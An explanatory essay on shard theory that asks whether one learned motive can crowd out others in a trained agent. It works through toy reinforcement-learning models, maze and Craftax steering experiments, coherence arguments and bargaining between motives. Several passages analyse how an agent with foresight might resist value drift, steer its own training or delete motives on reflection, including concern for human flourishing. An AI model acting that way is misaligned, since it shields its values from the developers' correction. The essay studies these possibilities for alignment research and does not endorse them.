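# Whether One Learned Value Comes to Dominate the Others in a Trained Agent, and What Animal and Human Motivation Suggests

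## What shards are and what it would mean for one to dominate

Shard theory is a research programme on how training shapes what an agent wants. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its proponents expect reward to give an agent many small learned motivations, which they call shards, rather than one goal. Each shard is active in some situations and idle in others. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the idea for human beings in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their account in a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc.

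Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI will look like ruthless, coherent optimisation or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". An intermediate possibility is that an agent might start out as the mishmash and one of its desires might then come to dominate the others. Whether that is likely depends on how shards form and on what "dominate" means. People on both sides of the argument often leave the term undefined.

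### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes its situation, acts, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its *policy*. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters that training adjusts.

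The simplest way to do so fits on one line. Suppose that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation, and θ for the parameters. Then

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable, and α is a small step size. A positive reward moves the parameters that way, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further. Practical methods usually compare the reward with an expected level and must divide credit among a long series of actions, but they use the same basic update.

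The formula changes the parts of the network that contributed to the action in the situation where it took place. *R* is only a multiplier, so the formula doesn't itself make the agent want reward, though the agent might still come to want it. A cleaning robot that earns reward for clear floors could come to care about clear floors, the owner's pleased tone of voice, or the reward counter itself. Caring about any of these would produce the rewarded actions during training, so reward would strengthen the computations behind any of them. This strengthening signal is called *reinforcement*.

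### From a lollipop to a shard

David Udell's overview of the programme, *Shard Theory* (2022), explains the idea with the example of a newborn baby. Udell treats the baby's neocortex as a network with random starting parameters, and the older brain structures beneath it as fixed circuitry that delivers reinforcement. The baby's movements are close to random at first, but eventually a lollipop lands on his tongue and the sugar activates the fixed circuitry. That circuitry cannot identify what led to the lollipop. Udell supposes that it follows some crude rule, such as strengthening whatever computations are running now that were not running a moment ago. One of those computations makes the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of his visual field. That computation is then more likely to run when a red disc next appears, and it grows stronger still if the reaching brings sugar again.

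This is the smallest kind of shard, which Udell calls a subshard. *Shard Theory*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines shards more generally (as of January 2026) as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks", whether biological or artificial.

"Contextually activated" means that a shard acts only when its trigger is present. The reaching computation, for example, does nothing in the dark. A shard also cannot respond to a trigger that the network does not represent. One commenter under Udell's overview argued that this allows the theory to make some predictions, and pointed to experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. On the commenter's account, past reinforcement for deference came mostly in the presence of such figures, so their presence triggers the deference shard. Evidence that people are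 unusually deferential around chihuahuas would count against the theory.

Small shards combine into larger ones by chaining. Suppose that a baby cries loudly and an adult brings a lollipop near. The sight of the red disc triggers the baby's reaching, the reaching brings sugar, and the reinforcement strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The combined shard works in more situations than the old one because the lollipop no longer has to be in view at the start. CHAI gives a social example in which a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger and generalise.

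Crude credit assignment is also Udell's reason to expect many shards. Many computations run in the perhaps half a minute before each lollipop arrives, and a crude rule strengthens all of them. Random twitches gain a little too, but they do not help bring about the next lollipop, so their gains do not add up. Over time, the agent builds up a wide range of proxies, things that reliably went along with reinforcement in the situations where it learned. Udell contrasts this with the view that a single proxy, settled more or less by chance, becomes the agent's one value. He considers that view poorly supported, but he is not confident in his own either, and he writes that the attempt to build shard theory into a predictive science will probably fail.

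On this account, some shards grow large enough to plan. Udell gives the example of a person who turns down the best law school that admitted them because they fear a career in big-firm law would strengthen a selfish streak they dislike. In shard terms, the career would repeatedly reinforce the selfish shard, so the person's other shards steer away from it while they still control the decision. Udell describes such episodes as a negotiation among shards. A commenter replied that the example can be explained without negotiation. The individual shards might be far too simple to strategize, and the planner that turns down the offer might be a larger group of shards that reinforcement had strengthened as a unit. That planner would protect its current aims whether or not the shards within it bargained.

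The commenter seems right, and the point affects how to read the word "dominate". A shard can gain influence without wanting to beat the others, either because training strengthens it or because the agent's plans keep leading to situations that trigger it.

### Values, desires and urges

Udell calls the products of this process "values", but one commenter thought "desires" or "preferences" would fit better throughout. The objection is fair as a point about ordinary English, since a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but would deny valuing smoking.

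A reply distinguished four meanings of "human values": what all humans have ever cared about in common, the ethical consensus of some group, what a particular person would say they endorse, and the machinery inside a particular person that makes them care about something, whether or not they endorse it. Shard theorists generally mean the machinery, a definition broad enough to cover very narrow aversions. In another comment, someone who had tested positive for COVID and realised they would have to isolate alone supposed that the experience might have left them with a narrow "value" against taking COVID tests. They conceded that such breadth was "a real cost" and preferred to call this an anti-test subshard. Someone replied that they would just call it an aversion.

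If every craving counts as a value, then a person who quits smoking for good has lost a value. That sounds like damage, even though they have kept everything they would call a value themselves. The broad definition can also lead us to mistake evidence that people keep many urges throughout life for evidence that they keep many commitments they would endorse. Here *shard* means the learned computation, *motive* means anything that pushes behaviour, whether or not the agent approves of it, and *value* follows the shard theorists' broad usage unless the word "endorsed" comes before it.

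### The question as a reader put it in 2022

Udell's overview, dated 11 August 2022 on LessWrong, ends with the hope that developers might give an AI system some shards for human values, along with many alien ones. The human-value shards would then represent those values inside the system and keep some influence as it grew more capable.

A reader asked what would stop the non-human shards from leaving the human ones "dominated and extinguished", and whether there was any reason to expect an equilibrium. The respondent said nothing would, except the human shards fighting for their own interests and succeeding to some extent. The respondent then asked why, if one shard usually takes over the rest, the reader has "a complex balance of values" and not just one, and added that most people would be careful about letting anyone rewrite their values. The respondent left open whether people with much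 more power over their own minds might collapse onto one part of their values, but expected that they would not and gave no argument for it.

The human example works well against the claim that reinforcement alone must leave only one shard. An adult has been through decades of reinforcement and still cares about food, friends, status and sleep. The example is less reassuring about the particular shards the reader had asked about, the ones on which human interests would depend, because a mind can lose any given motive and still keep a rich balance of others. It is also unclear how far a human case carries over to an artificial agent, whose body, training and circumstances differ.

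The two sides may also have been discussing different outcomes. One value can dominate the others without extinguishing them. For example, a person with a complex balance of values may still spend nearly all of their waking hours on one of them.

### Four senses of "dominate"

The division that follows is this reference's own and not standard in the literature. Take a household robot whose developers rewarded it for tidying and for keeping its elderly owner company. Suppose that it comes out of training with two shards. Clutter triggers the tidying shard, which pushes the robot to put things away. The owner's voice triggers the companionship shard, which pushes it to go over and talk. (A closer look might break "tidying" into separate shards for dishes, floors and laundry. The definitions above give no rule for where one shard stops and the next begins, so claims that "one" shard dominates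 always assume some way of counting.)

*Momentary control* means that one motive guides behaviour now and the others can guide it later. For example, if the owner speaks while the robot is loading the dishwasher, the robot finishes the plates before going to her. Udell describes a harsher human case, in which a drinker alternates between carefully avoiding the bar and bingeing. The drinker's other shards prevent the alcohol shard from activating by keeping the drinker away from anything connected with drink, but once such a cue appears, the alcohol shard takes over.

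*Crowding out* means that training strengthens one motive until the others no longer affect behaviour. Suppose the robot is trained for another year with reward only for tidying. Training weakens the computations behind companionship, or reuses their parameters for something else, until the owner's voice no longer affects what the robot does, even when the house is spotless. This is the closest match to the reader's term "extinguished".

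In *one-sided allocation*, several motives survive, but one receives nearly all the agent's effort or resources. In a sixteen-hour day, the robot tidies for fifteen and a half hours and sits with the owner for thirty minutes, so both shards still influence its behaviour. Udell's hope for AI allows for this kind of outcome. He imagines the shards' aims combined in one utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes to which each shard contributes a term. He argues that even if the human-value shards get only a small fraction of it, a small fraction of everything within civilisation's reach is a great deal.

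*Removal on reflection* means that the agent examines its own motives and discards or rewrites some of them. Suppose the robot gains the ability to edit its own parameters. It might notice that conversation keeps interrupting the tidying and delete the companionship shard. It could equally conclude that tidiness only mattered for the owner's sake, and keep companionship instead. The commenter who disliked the word "values" meant this kind of removal when warning that an AI might erase some of its desires to become more coherent, as a person might try to lose a taste for junk food. The erased desires could include those for human flourishing.

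### Why evidence for one sense need not support another

Suppose a visitor watches the robot ignore its owner three times in an afternoon. That observation is consistent with all four senses of dominance. It shows little that wasn't already obvious, even about momentary control, because a robot with one body cannot go to the kitchen and the armchair at once. Any agent in that position has to act on one motive at a time, however many it has.

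A better test for crowding out would be to clear away the clutter and have the owner speak. If the robot goes over and talks to her, the companionship shard has survived. If it goes looking for dust instead, crowding out becomes more likely, but one failure is weak evidence because shards depend on context. For example, the owner may always have spoken from her armchair during training, and now she is standing in the hall. To show that a shard is gone, an experimenter has to test the robot across the range of situations in which reinforcement built the shard.

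Measuring allocation requires a different record, one of how the hours are divided over many weeks. Even then, a ratio of thirty-one to one in time does not show that one motive is thirty-one times as strong. The owner may sleep for much of the day, or she may want only half an hour of company, after which more talk is worth little to either shard.

Watching a robot that cannot edit itself cannot settle what it would do if it could. Someone who argues that agents keep several values over time might point out that the robot has chatted with its owner every evening for ten years. This shows that the habit has not been crowded out so far, but the chats might last only two minutes, and the robot might delete the habit as soon as it could. A robot that examined its motives and chose to keep all of them could still spend its days washing dishes.

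One kind of dominance can lead to another. If the tidying shard always determines what the agent does in the moment while training continues, training reinforces that shard and seldom reinforces the companionship shard. Whether the companionship shard then fades depends on what training does to a shard that nothing triggers.

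## Can training strengthen one shard until the others fade?

The usual argument that training can do this relies on a feedback loop. Reward strengthens the computation that led to it, so a shard that often drives the agent's actions is often reinforced, and then drives them more often still. The other shards drive fewer actions and so have fewer chances to be strengthened. After enough training, the argument goes, only one shard should be left.

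The argument is right about some agents, but it omits that, under the learning rule, each reward strengthens a common action less than a rare one. A small worked example shows when one shard does take over.

### Two shards in one situation

Suppose the household robot is standing in the hall, with clutter in front of it and its owner talking behind it, and can respond to only one of them. Call the tidying shard A and the companionship shard B, and let *p* be the probability that A acts. The model that follows is an illustration far simpler than a real network, and shard theorists do not offer it as their own.

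Measure A's lead over B by z = log(p/(1−p)). The lead is zero when the two shards are equally likely to act, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The update rule given earlier multiplies a step size α, the reward, and the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with the parameter. Here the parameter is z, and that rate is 1−p for A's action and −p for B's. So:

- with probability p, A acts and z rises by α · rA · (1−p);
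- with probability 1−p, B acts and z falls by α · rB · p.

The average change is therefore

E[Δz] = α · p(1−p)(rA − rB)

The frequencies have cancelled out. Suppose p is 0.9 and both actions earn a reward of 1. In ten typical episodes, A acts nine times and gains 0.1α each time, while B acts once and gains 0.9α, so both gain 0.9α in total. Acting often gives A no average advantage by itself. On average, the shard that earns more each time it acts gains on the other. The factor p(1−p) only sets the speed of this change, which is highest when the shards are evenly matched and close to zero when one of them nearly always acts.

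Now suppose that tidying always earns 1 and conversation always earns 0.8. Because tidying always earns more, A takes over. With α = 0.1 and an even start, the average drift cuts B's share to 1% in about 5,400 episodes and to 0.1% in about 51,000. B's share never reaches zero, but a robot that ignores its owner 999 times in 1,000 has for practical purposes stopped responding to her in the hall. The feedback argument is therefore correct in this case, even though the difference in reward is modest.

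If conversation also earns 1, the average change in z is zero at every p. Individual episodes still move z up or down, but the moves get smaller near the extremes. Their variance is about 25 times lower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Chance can therefore carry the robot to a 99 to 1 mix, where it will tend to stay for a long time, and two robots with identical rewards could finish training with opposite habits. Many training methods, however, subtract the expected reward from the actual reward before each update. If both actions reliably earn 1, the difference is zero and this drift disappears.

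Rewards can also fall with use. A robot that tidies all day runs out of clutter, and an owner who has talked all day would like some quiet. Let p be the share of the time that the tidying shard, A, acts, with the conversation shard, B, acting the rest of the time. If tidying earns rA = 2(1−p) and conversation earns rB = p, each reward shrinks as its own shard acts more. The rewards are equal at p = 2/3. At p = 0.8, tidying earns 0.4 and conversation earns 0.8, so training shifts the robot towards conversation. At p = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, so training shifts it towards tidying. The robot settles into tidying around twice as often as it talks, and longer training does not make B fade. Satiation in animals has a similar effect.

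Whether one shard takes over therefore depends heavily on how the developers write the reward. A takeover is more likely if the robot earns full reward for every dish it washes, no matter how many it has already washed. If the reward depends only on whether the kitchen is clean, other shards can still influence what the robot does once it is.

### Entropy and the variety of actions

Developers can also resist a takeover on purpose. A common method adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how varied the agent's actions are. For two options it is h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which is largest at an even mix. If the bonus has weight τ, the average change in z becomes

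α · p(1−p)(rA − rB − τz)

and the lead stops growing at z = (rA − rB)/τ. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 and τ = 0.1, p settles at about 0.88, so B still acts roughly one time in eight. With τ = 0.01, B acts about once in 500 million times. A bonus that is too small relative to the difference in reward hardly protects the weaker shard at all.

When the bonus is weak or absent, reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of things an agent does. Engineers who train language models this way call the extreme case entropy collapse. This loss of variety is weak evidence that motives are disappearing, because it is measured in actions, and one motive can produce many different actions while several motives can produce the same one. A robot with only a tidying shard might score well on variety by alternating between dishes, floors and laundry. A robot that brings its owner fresh tea every hour and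 takes away the old cup would score badly, even though it might be acting on both of its shards each time.

Likewise, when p reaches 0.999 for the robot in the hall, the computations behind companionship may still be intact but lose to tidying whenever the two compete. To find out, someone would have to remove the clutter or look inside the network.

### When different situations trigger the shards

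The shards compete in the hall because both triggers are present there. For much of the day the robot meets the triggers separately, with dirty plates in the kitchen and its owner's voice beside her armchair. If the policy keeps a separate z for each place, an hour of rewarded washing-up doesn't change how the robot responds when its owner speaks from the armchair, because the update rule only changes the probability of actions in the situation the robot was in. Each shard can then become almost certain to act in its own setting.

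Under this simple rule, training neither strengthens nor weakens a shard that nothing triggers. That conflicts with one reading of *Broad Picture of Human Values*, an essay on shard theory which claims that a lollipop shard will "atrophy and die out" if other shards suppress it too many times. The claim is plausible for a person who passes a sweet shop every morning and gets something better by walking on. The shop triggers the lollipop shard, a competing action wins, and the reward for that action makes the person less likely to go in next time. If a person moves to a town with no sweet shops, the shard gets no reward, but rewards for other actions don't weaken it either, and the craving might return at the first shop window.

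Real networks protect shards less than a policy with separate settings for each situation would, because situations share parameters. An update in the kitchen can also change what the robot does beside the armchair. Some training methods also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which gradually weakens computations that reward no longer reinforces.

Separate triggers protect a narrow shard well against other narrow shards, but much less against a broad shard that is active everywhere. According to some accounts of shard theory, the shards that can plan will become active in nearly every situation. A broad tidying shard would then compete with the companionship shard even beside the armchair. If the tidying shard's strength is a single quantity that carries over from place to place, the reward it receives in the kitchen makes it more likely to win everywhere, while the companionship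 shard grows stronger only when the owner speaks. The robot's plans might also keep it away from her, and the companionship shard would then receive no reward.

### Avoiding experiences that would strengthen a rival

The discussion so far assumes that the agent takes whatever reward comes along, but an agent that can plan may foresee how an experience would change it and avoid that experience. Shard theorists use *value drift* to mean a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance among the shards active in everyday life. They expect capable agents to resist it.

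One example is the applicant who turned down law school. Udell points out in *Shard Theory* that the refusal is puzzling if the person has one fixed utility function, since a well-paid job would then be only a means to an end. His other example is heroin. Most people never take it, even though they know it activates the brain's reinforcement circuitry very strongly. On Udell's account, they avoid the first dose because they foresee that heroin would strengthen a drug shard so much that their other values would go unserved.

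The two-shard formula shows why the first dose is the one to avoid. In an invented example, the chance p of taking the drug on a given occasion is one in a million, the reward is 100, and α is 0.1. The average pull towards the drug is tiny because p(1−p) is tiny, and training never reinforces an action that the agent never takes. But a single dose would raise z by about 10, and the chance of taking the drug on the next occasion would jump to about one in 46. A second dose would raise it above 99%. The example is not evidence about real addiction, but it shows how an agent that always abstains could keep its values for a long time even when an enormous reward is available, and how quickly a single lapse could change them.

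*PeliGrietzer's Shortform* proposes an experiment to look for this kind of resistance in a trained agent. The agent first learns to avoid anything that reduces its ability to jump. The experimenter then introduces green potions, which reduce that ability but multiply the reward enough that drinking them increases the total. PeliGrietzer's weak hypothesis is that the agent will try the potions and then avoid them. The post also allows that the reward might reinforce drinking faster than the agent learns that the potions impair its jumping. In that case, the existing shard would fail to protect the agent's ability to jump because the agent recognized the danger too late.

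The commenter's objection to the law-school case, that a single planner would protect its aims without bargaining among shards, also applies to heroin. The commenter agreed that both examples count against the idea that people simply want reinforcement, since someone who did would take the heroin. But designs without bargaining shards would also avoid it, because almost any agent that plans for a goal will achieve more of it by keeping that goal. The brain's structure might allow a planner to grow smoothly without ever containing separate parts, or some other learning process might reinforce coherence itself.

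Self-protection won't necessarily keep an agent's motives varied, because it preserves whatever currently controls the agent's plans. If several shards share control, each gives the agent some reason to resist changes that would weaken that shard. If one shard is already in control, self-protection helps keep it there, and the agent may have no reason to protect the rest.

An agent can also fail to foresee slow changes to its values. Shard theorists give the example of Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man. She would reject a plan to convert to please him. But going to church with him seems respectful and interesting, he is happy when she comes, and each visit reinforces the habit, until she has a religious shard that she never decided to acquire. One reader replied that if all of Alice's shards draw on the same picture of the world, a prediction of where the visits lead should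 be as available to the atheist shard as to any other. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that she thinks the whole sequence through, and people often don't.

An AI system in training has less freedom than Alice because its developers choose the tasks. But its own actions still affect what training reinforces, so an agent with enough foresight might have some influence over how its values change.

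### Do earlier motives survive later training?

The closest experimental test is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained small neural networks to walk through mazes to a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 had one training stage of three million steps, and 96 had a second stage of the same length with a different object as the goal.

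Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, including pairs with colours and shapes that the agent had never seen. If later training replaced earlier motives, the two-stage agents should have gone for whichever object resembled their second goal.

After training on a second goal, agents were still attracted to features that had appeared only in the first. Agents whose training had covered more features also pursued more kinds of object. But an established preference could keep a new one from becoming as strong. Agents that had learned to seek a red diamond and then trained on a red cross became more attracted to red, but they ended up much less attracted to crosses than agents that had trained only on the red cross.

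The mathematical model that Brown and Young fitted to these choices closely resembles the two-shard formula. It assigns each feature a value, adds the values up for each object, and changes them at a rate proportional to

(1 − τv) · p(1−p)

where v is the object's total value, p is the probability that the agent goes to it, and τ is the weight on an entropy bonus. Growth stops when v reaches 1/τ. Suppose for simplicity that 1/τ is 4, that every feature learns equally fast, and that all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red 2 and diamond 2. Training next on a red cross starts from a total of 2, because red is already worth 2, and the remaining 2 splits equally. The agent ends with red 3, cross 1 and diamond 2. An agent that had trained only on the red cross would have red 2 and cross 2. Red has gained, the cross has learned less than it would have alone, and the diamond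 has kept its value because no diamond appeared in the second stage.

In the model, the agent would have valued the diamond less if the diamond had been present during training. When a maze contains a second, unrewarded object, the model's update also lowers the value of that object's features, in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose it. A preference fades when it competes with the rewarded one in the same maze and survives when training never activates it, much like the robot's shards in the hall and by the armchair. Brown and Young trained further agents with such objects present. A version of the model fitted without data from these agents predicted their choices with an average error of about 0.15, compared with 0.37 for random guessing.

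Training history mattered. A version of the model that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the full model. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that ignored order did almost as well.

These results count against the idea that a new reward quickly wipes out an old motive, at least in agents this small after two training stages of equal length. They don't show what would happen if the second stage were a hundred times as long. Brown and Young also used one network design and trained each agent once. Because they measured choices, their results don't show whether an agent that walks towards blue diamonds has a lasting motive to reach them or a visual system that still responds to blue in a way that happens to steer it.

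### Looking for motives inside the network

Evidence about motives is stronger if researchers can change a network's internal representation of a target and see the agent go somewhere else. In 2023 a group that included Turner tried this on a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Training on one reward had produced two tendencies and eliminated neither. The group found eleven channels, which are grids of numbers inside the network, that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the agent by editing them. This comes closer to measuring a motive than recording the agent's choices does, although a stored location may only help the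 agent navigate.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extended that work to a game with several targets. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. After about 800 million training steps, it entered a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different target in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

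Training left the agent able to pursue targets other than the blue key, although its ordinary behaviour in the cross maze barely showed this. When the researcher added the same number to every value in one layer of the network, the agent went for the green key up to 94% of the time. Subtracting a number sent it to the red key up to 52% of the time, and shifting the values in the first layer sent it to the gem in half of the trials. The agent could still find its way around the maze throughout.

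The keys are an imperfect stand-in for competing shards, though, because they were stages of one task. The agent needed all of them to finish, so training did not favor eliminating any. Largely the same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels, so whatever counts as a "shard" here is closer to a setting of shared machinery than to a separate part. The shifts pushed the network into states it would not normally enter, and most of the results come from a single saved copy of one agent.

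A third experiment changed the network's parameters instead of its momentary activity. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (June 2025) studied an agent with five million parameters that had played Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, for a billion steps. The game rewards many achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher first looked for a stored goal by training simple classifiers to predict the agent's next target from its internal activity. These classifiers did no better than ones given only the contents of the game screen, and steering the agent with what they had learned did not change its goals.

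The researcher then trained copies of the agent, each on a single reward such as killing cows or making torches, and transferred the parameters that had changed most back into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million parameters was enough for the original to score as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Extra training on one activity evidently did not require changing the whole network. However, the retraining penalised large changes to the parameters, which may partly explain why so few had to be transferred.

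When the researcher transferred the changes for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both, as one would expect if different situations trigger different tendencies. The researcher suggests that the retraining strengthened existing shards, and describes them as immediate associations without long-term planning. That may be right, but the experiment measured scores, and a higher cow score could mean either that the agent is more inclined to hunt cows or only that it is better at hunting them.

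The scores also cover only the new rewards, so they don't measure what happened to the agent's older pursuits. To test for crowding out, a researcher could keep training the agent on cows alone, periodically place it where there are no cows, and check whether it still pursues achievements unrelated to hunting.

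## Does consistent choice require a single goal?

An agent could finish training with several working shards and still have a reason to merge them, because conflicting shards waste effort. Suppose the household robot leaves the dishes half washed to see whether its owner is awake, finds her asleep, and comes back to cold water. The trip has set back the cleaning without gaining the robot any company.

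An influential argument in AI alignment generalises from cases like this. According to this argument, agents lose things they care about when they choose inconsistently, so capable agents will stop doing so and will then act as if they had a single utility function. A single utility function can contain many values, so it need not represent a single goal. Even so, an agent with such a function may devote all its resources to one of those values.

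### The coherence argument

The simplest inconsistency is a circle of preferences. Suppose the robot can spend the evening on laundry, dishes or conversation. It prefers dishes to laundry, conversation to dishes, and laundry to conversation. The owner's grandson controls the schedule and takes one minute of battery life for each change. The robot starts with laundry, gives up a minute to switch to dishes, another to switch to conversation, and a third to switch back to laundry. It has lost three minutes of battery life and is doing the same task as before. After a hundred rounds it has lost five hours. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

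In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, sets out the argument that people build on such cases. The first premise is that an agent which doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes) is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies. If both premises are true, sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

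John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what acting that way requires. By their theorem, an agent's choices fit some expected utility function if and only if its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
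- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The grandson's trick works only on an agent that violates Transitivity. The first premise needs a comparable penalty for violating each of the others.

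The premise about advanced agents is a forecast, and it is more plausible for some inconsistencies than for others. A money pump needs someone to operate it, so a robot with circular preferences loses nothing by them if its owner has no grandson to exploit them. Training should remove a habit that hurts the robot's performance every day, such as abandoning the dishes, much sooner than an inconsistency that never comes up. Researchers can measure how consistently real systems such as language models choose.

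### One function with many terms

Suppose that both premises are true. The robot could still have the utility function

U = 0.51 · tidiness + 0.49 · company

This function ranks every outcome, and the robot's preferences never form a cycle. Consistency limits how the robot trades one value against the other. It can't give up two hours of company for one of tidying in the morning and insist on the opposite rate in the afternoon, unless something that matters to it has changed. But the four axioms don't limit the number of terms, so a function with a thousand terms can satisfy them as well as one with a single term.

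Udell argues in *Shard Theory* that shards are what a utility function looks like in an agent of limited size. A full ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to store, but a brain can hold a rough version, split into a few shards that each represent one term of the function. On this view, an agent becomes more consistent by improving the exchange rates between its shards, and all of the shards can survive that process.

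### How one term can still receive everything

Treat the robot's day as one unit of time and let x be the share that goes to tidying. If each value grows in direct proportion to the time it gets, the total is

0.51x + 0.49(1−x) = 0.49 + 0.02x

which keeps rising until x = 1. The robot tidies all day. An even split would have scored 0.50 instead of 0.51, so the companionship shard loses all its time over a difference of 0.01.

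If both values have diminishing returns, modeled here as logarithms, the total is 0.51 log x + 0.49 log(1−x), where x is the fraction of the day spent tidying. Moving a minute from conversation to tidying raises the total as long as 0.51/x is greater than 0.49/(1−x). The two are equal at x = 0.51, so the robot tidies for 51% of the day and talks for 49%.

When returns diminish more slowly, the lower-weighted value gets a smaller share of the day, especially if the weights are far apart. With square roots in place of logarithms, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 still split the day about 52 to 48. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 split it 90 to 10 with logarithms, but with square roots the lower-weighted value gets only about 1.2%.

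The robot that tidies all day still has its companionship shard. If a broken dishwasher made tidying 5% less productive, the effective weight on tidying would fall to about 0.485, and the robot would switch to talking all day. One value can therefore take all of the robot's time without crowding out the other. This requires the two values to compete for the same resource, and a robot that can chat while it dries the plates has less time to divide between them.

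These examples bear on Udell's hope that even a small weight on human values would secure a worthwhile share of an AI system's resources. With a weight of 1%, human values may get nothing if the function is linear, but they get 1% of the resources if all the terms are logarithmic. Udell's hope therefore depends on diminishing returns, on human interests needing few resources to satisfy, or on an agreement that guarantees a share of resources and not only a weight.

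The result also depends on which values have diminishing returns. Suppose company has them and tidying doesn't, so the robot maximises 0.51 · (hours of tidying) + 0.49 · log(hours of company). It will spend 0.49/0.51 hours, or about 58 minutes, on company however much time it has, which is 6% of a sixteen-hour day. If the owner bought more robots, with a thousand hours a day between them, company would get about 0.1%. As an agent's resources grow, a value that is easy to satisfy can receive as much as before while its share of the total becomes tiny.

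### The values handshake

Shards that can obstruct one another might do better to agree on terms in advance. In discussions of AI, such an agreement is called a values handshake. *Value Handshakes*, a topic page on LessWrong, describes it as a form of trade between superintelligences. In its example, taken from an essay by Scott Alexander, a human-built AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien-built AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fight, either could lose everything, and both would use resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. Each can expect to get more of what it wants if they agree to make a mixture of the two.

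*Trade or merge?*, a post to the mailing list SL4, proposed that AIs in this position would jointly build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. Each side would only have to check the successor as it was being built, which, according to the post, is much easier than verifying what code an existing rival is running.

Udell applies the idea inside a single mind. He claims that in the limit of perfect negotiation, the shards together would act much like a maximiser of a blended utility function. The reasoning is standard in economics. Perfect negotiators would make every available change that helped one shard without hurting another. If they can also agree to lotteries, the resulting arrangement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Poor negotiators miss some of these changes, which is how Udell explains his binge drinker.

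The terms of the deal depend on what each shard could get without one. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, the payoffs they would receive if talks failed. Suppose the tidying shard and the companionship shard are dividing one unit, that payoffs are linear, and that the fallbacks are a and b. The solution maximises (x − a)(1 − x − b), which gives the tidying shard

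x = (1 + a − b)/2

If both shards would get nothing without a deal, they split the unit equally. If the tidying shard would get 0.4 without a deal and the companionship shard nothing, the deal creates a surplus of 0.6. Each shard gets half of that on top of its fallback, so the tidying shard ends up with 0.7 and the companionship shard with 0.3. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when the parties can compensate each other freely, Nash's solution always maximizes the surplus and divides it equally.

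Unequal power affects a bargain by changing each side's fallback, which is what it can expect without a deal. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* works through bargains between two moral camps, including one with an 80 to 20 balance of power. Suppose that a fight between two such sides would destroy a quarter of the resources at stake. The stronger side could expect 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from fighting and the weaker side 0.15, so Nash's solution gives them 0.725 and 0.275. The weaker side gets more than 20% because the deal saves the quarter that fighting would destroy, and the two sides split that saving equally.

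If shards in one agent don't reach a bargain, the natural fallback is the share of control that their existing triggers already give them. For example, a tidying shard that is active in nearly every room might control 90% of the robot's time and a companionship shard 5%, with the remaining 5% wasted. The bargain would split the wasted time equally, giving them 92.5% and 7.5%, and would otherwise preserve the balance that training produced.

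Shards that cannot negotiate may do even worse. Udell expects planning shards to "completely route around" smaller, simpler ones whose aims conflict with theirs. One such simple shard might be a robot's trained impulse, involving no planning, to comfort someone who is crying. Bargaining would protect that impulse only if a more capable shard favored keeping it.

Even a fair bargain between shards can leave one of them with all the agent's time. Equal weights in a linear function don't produce an equal split. If x is one shard's share of the time, 0.5x + 0.5(1−x) is 0.5 for every x, so the agent has no reason to choose one division over another. The bargain would also need a rule for dividing the time. But for a shard with linear payoffs, a fair coin toss for all the time has the same expected payoff as a guaranteed half. Two such shards could therefore settle the division fairly with a single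 toss, and the loser would never act again.

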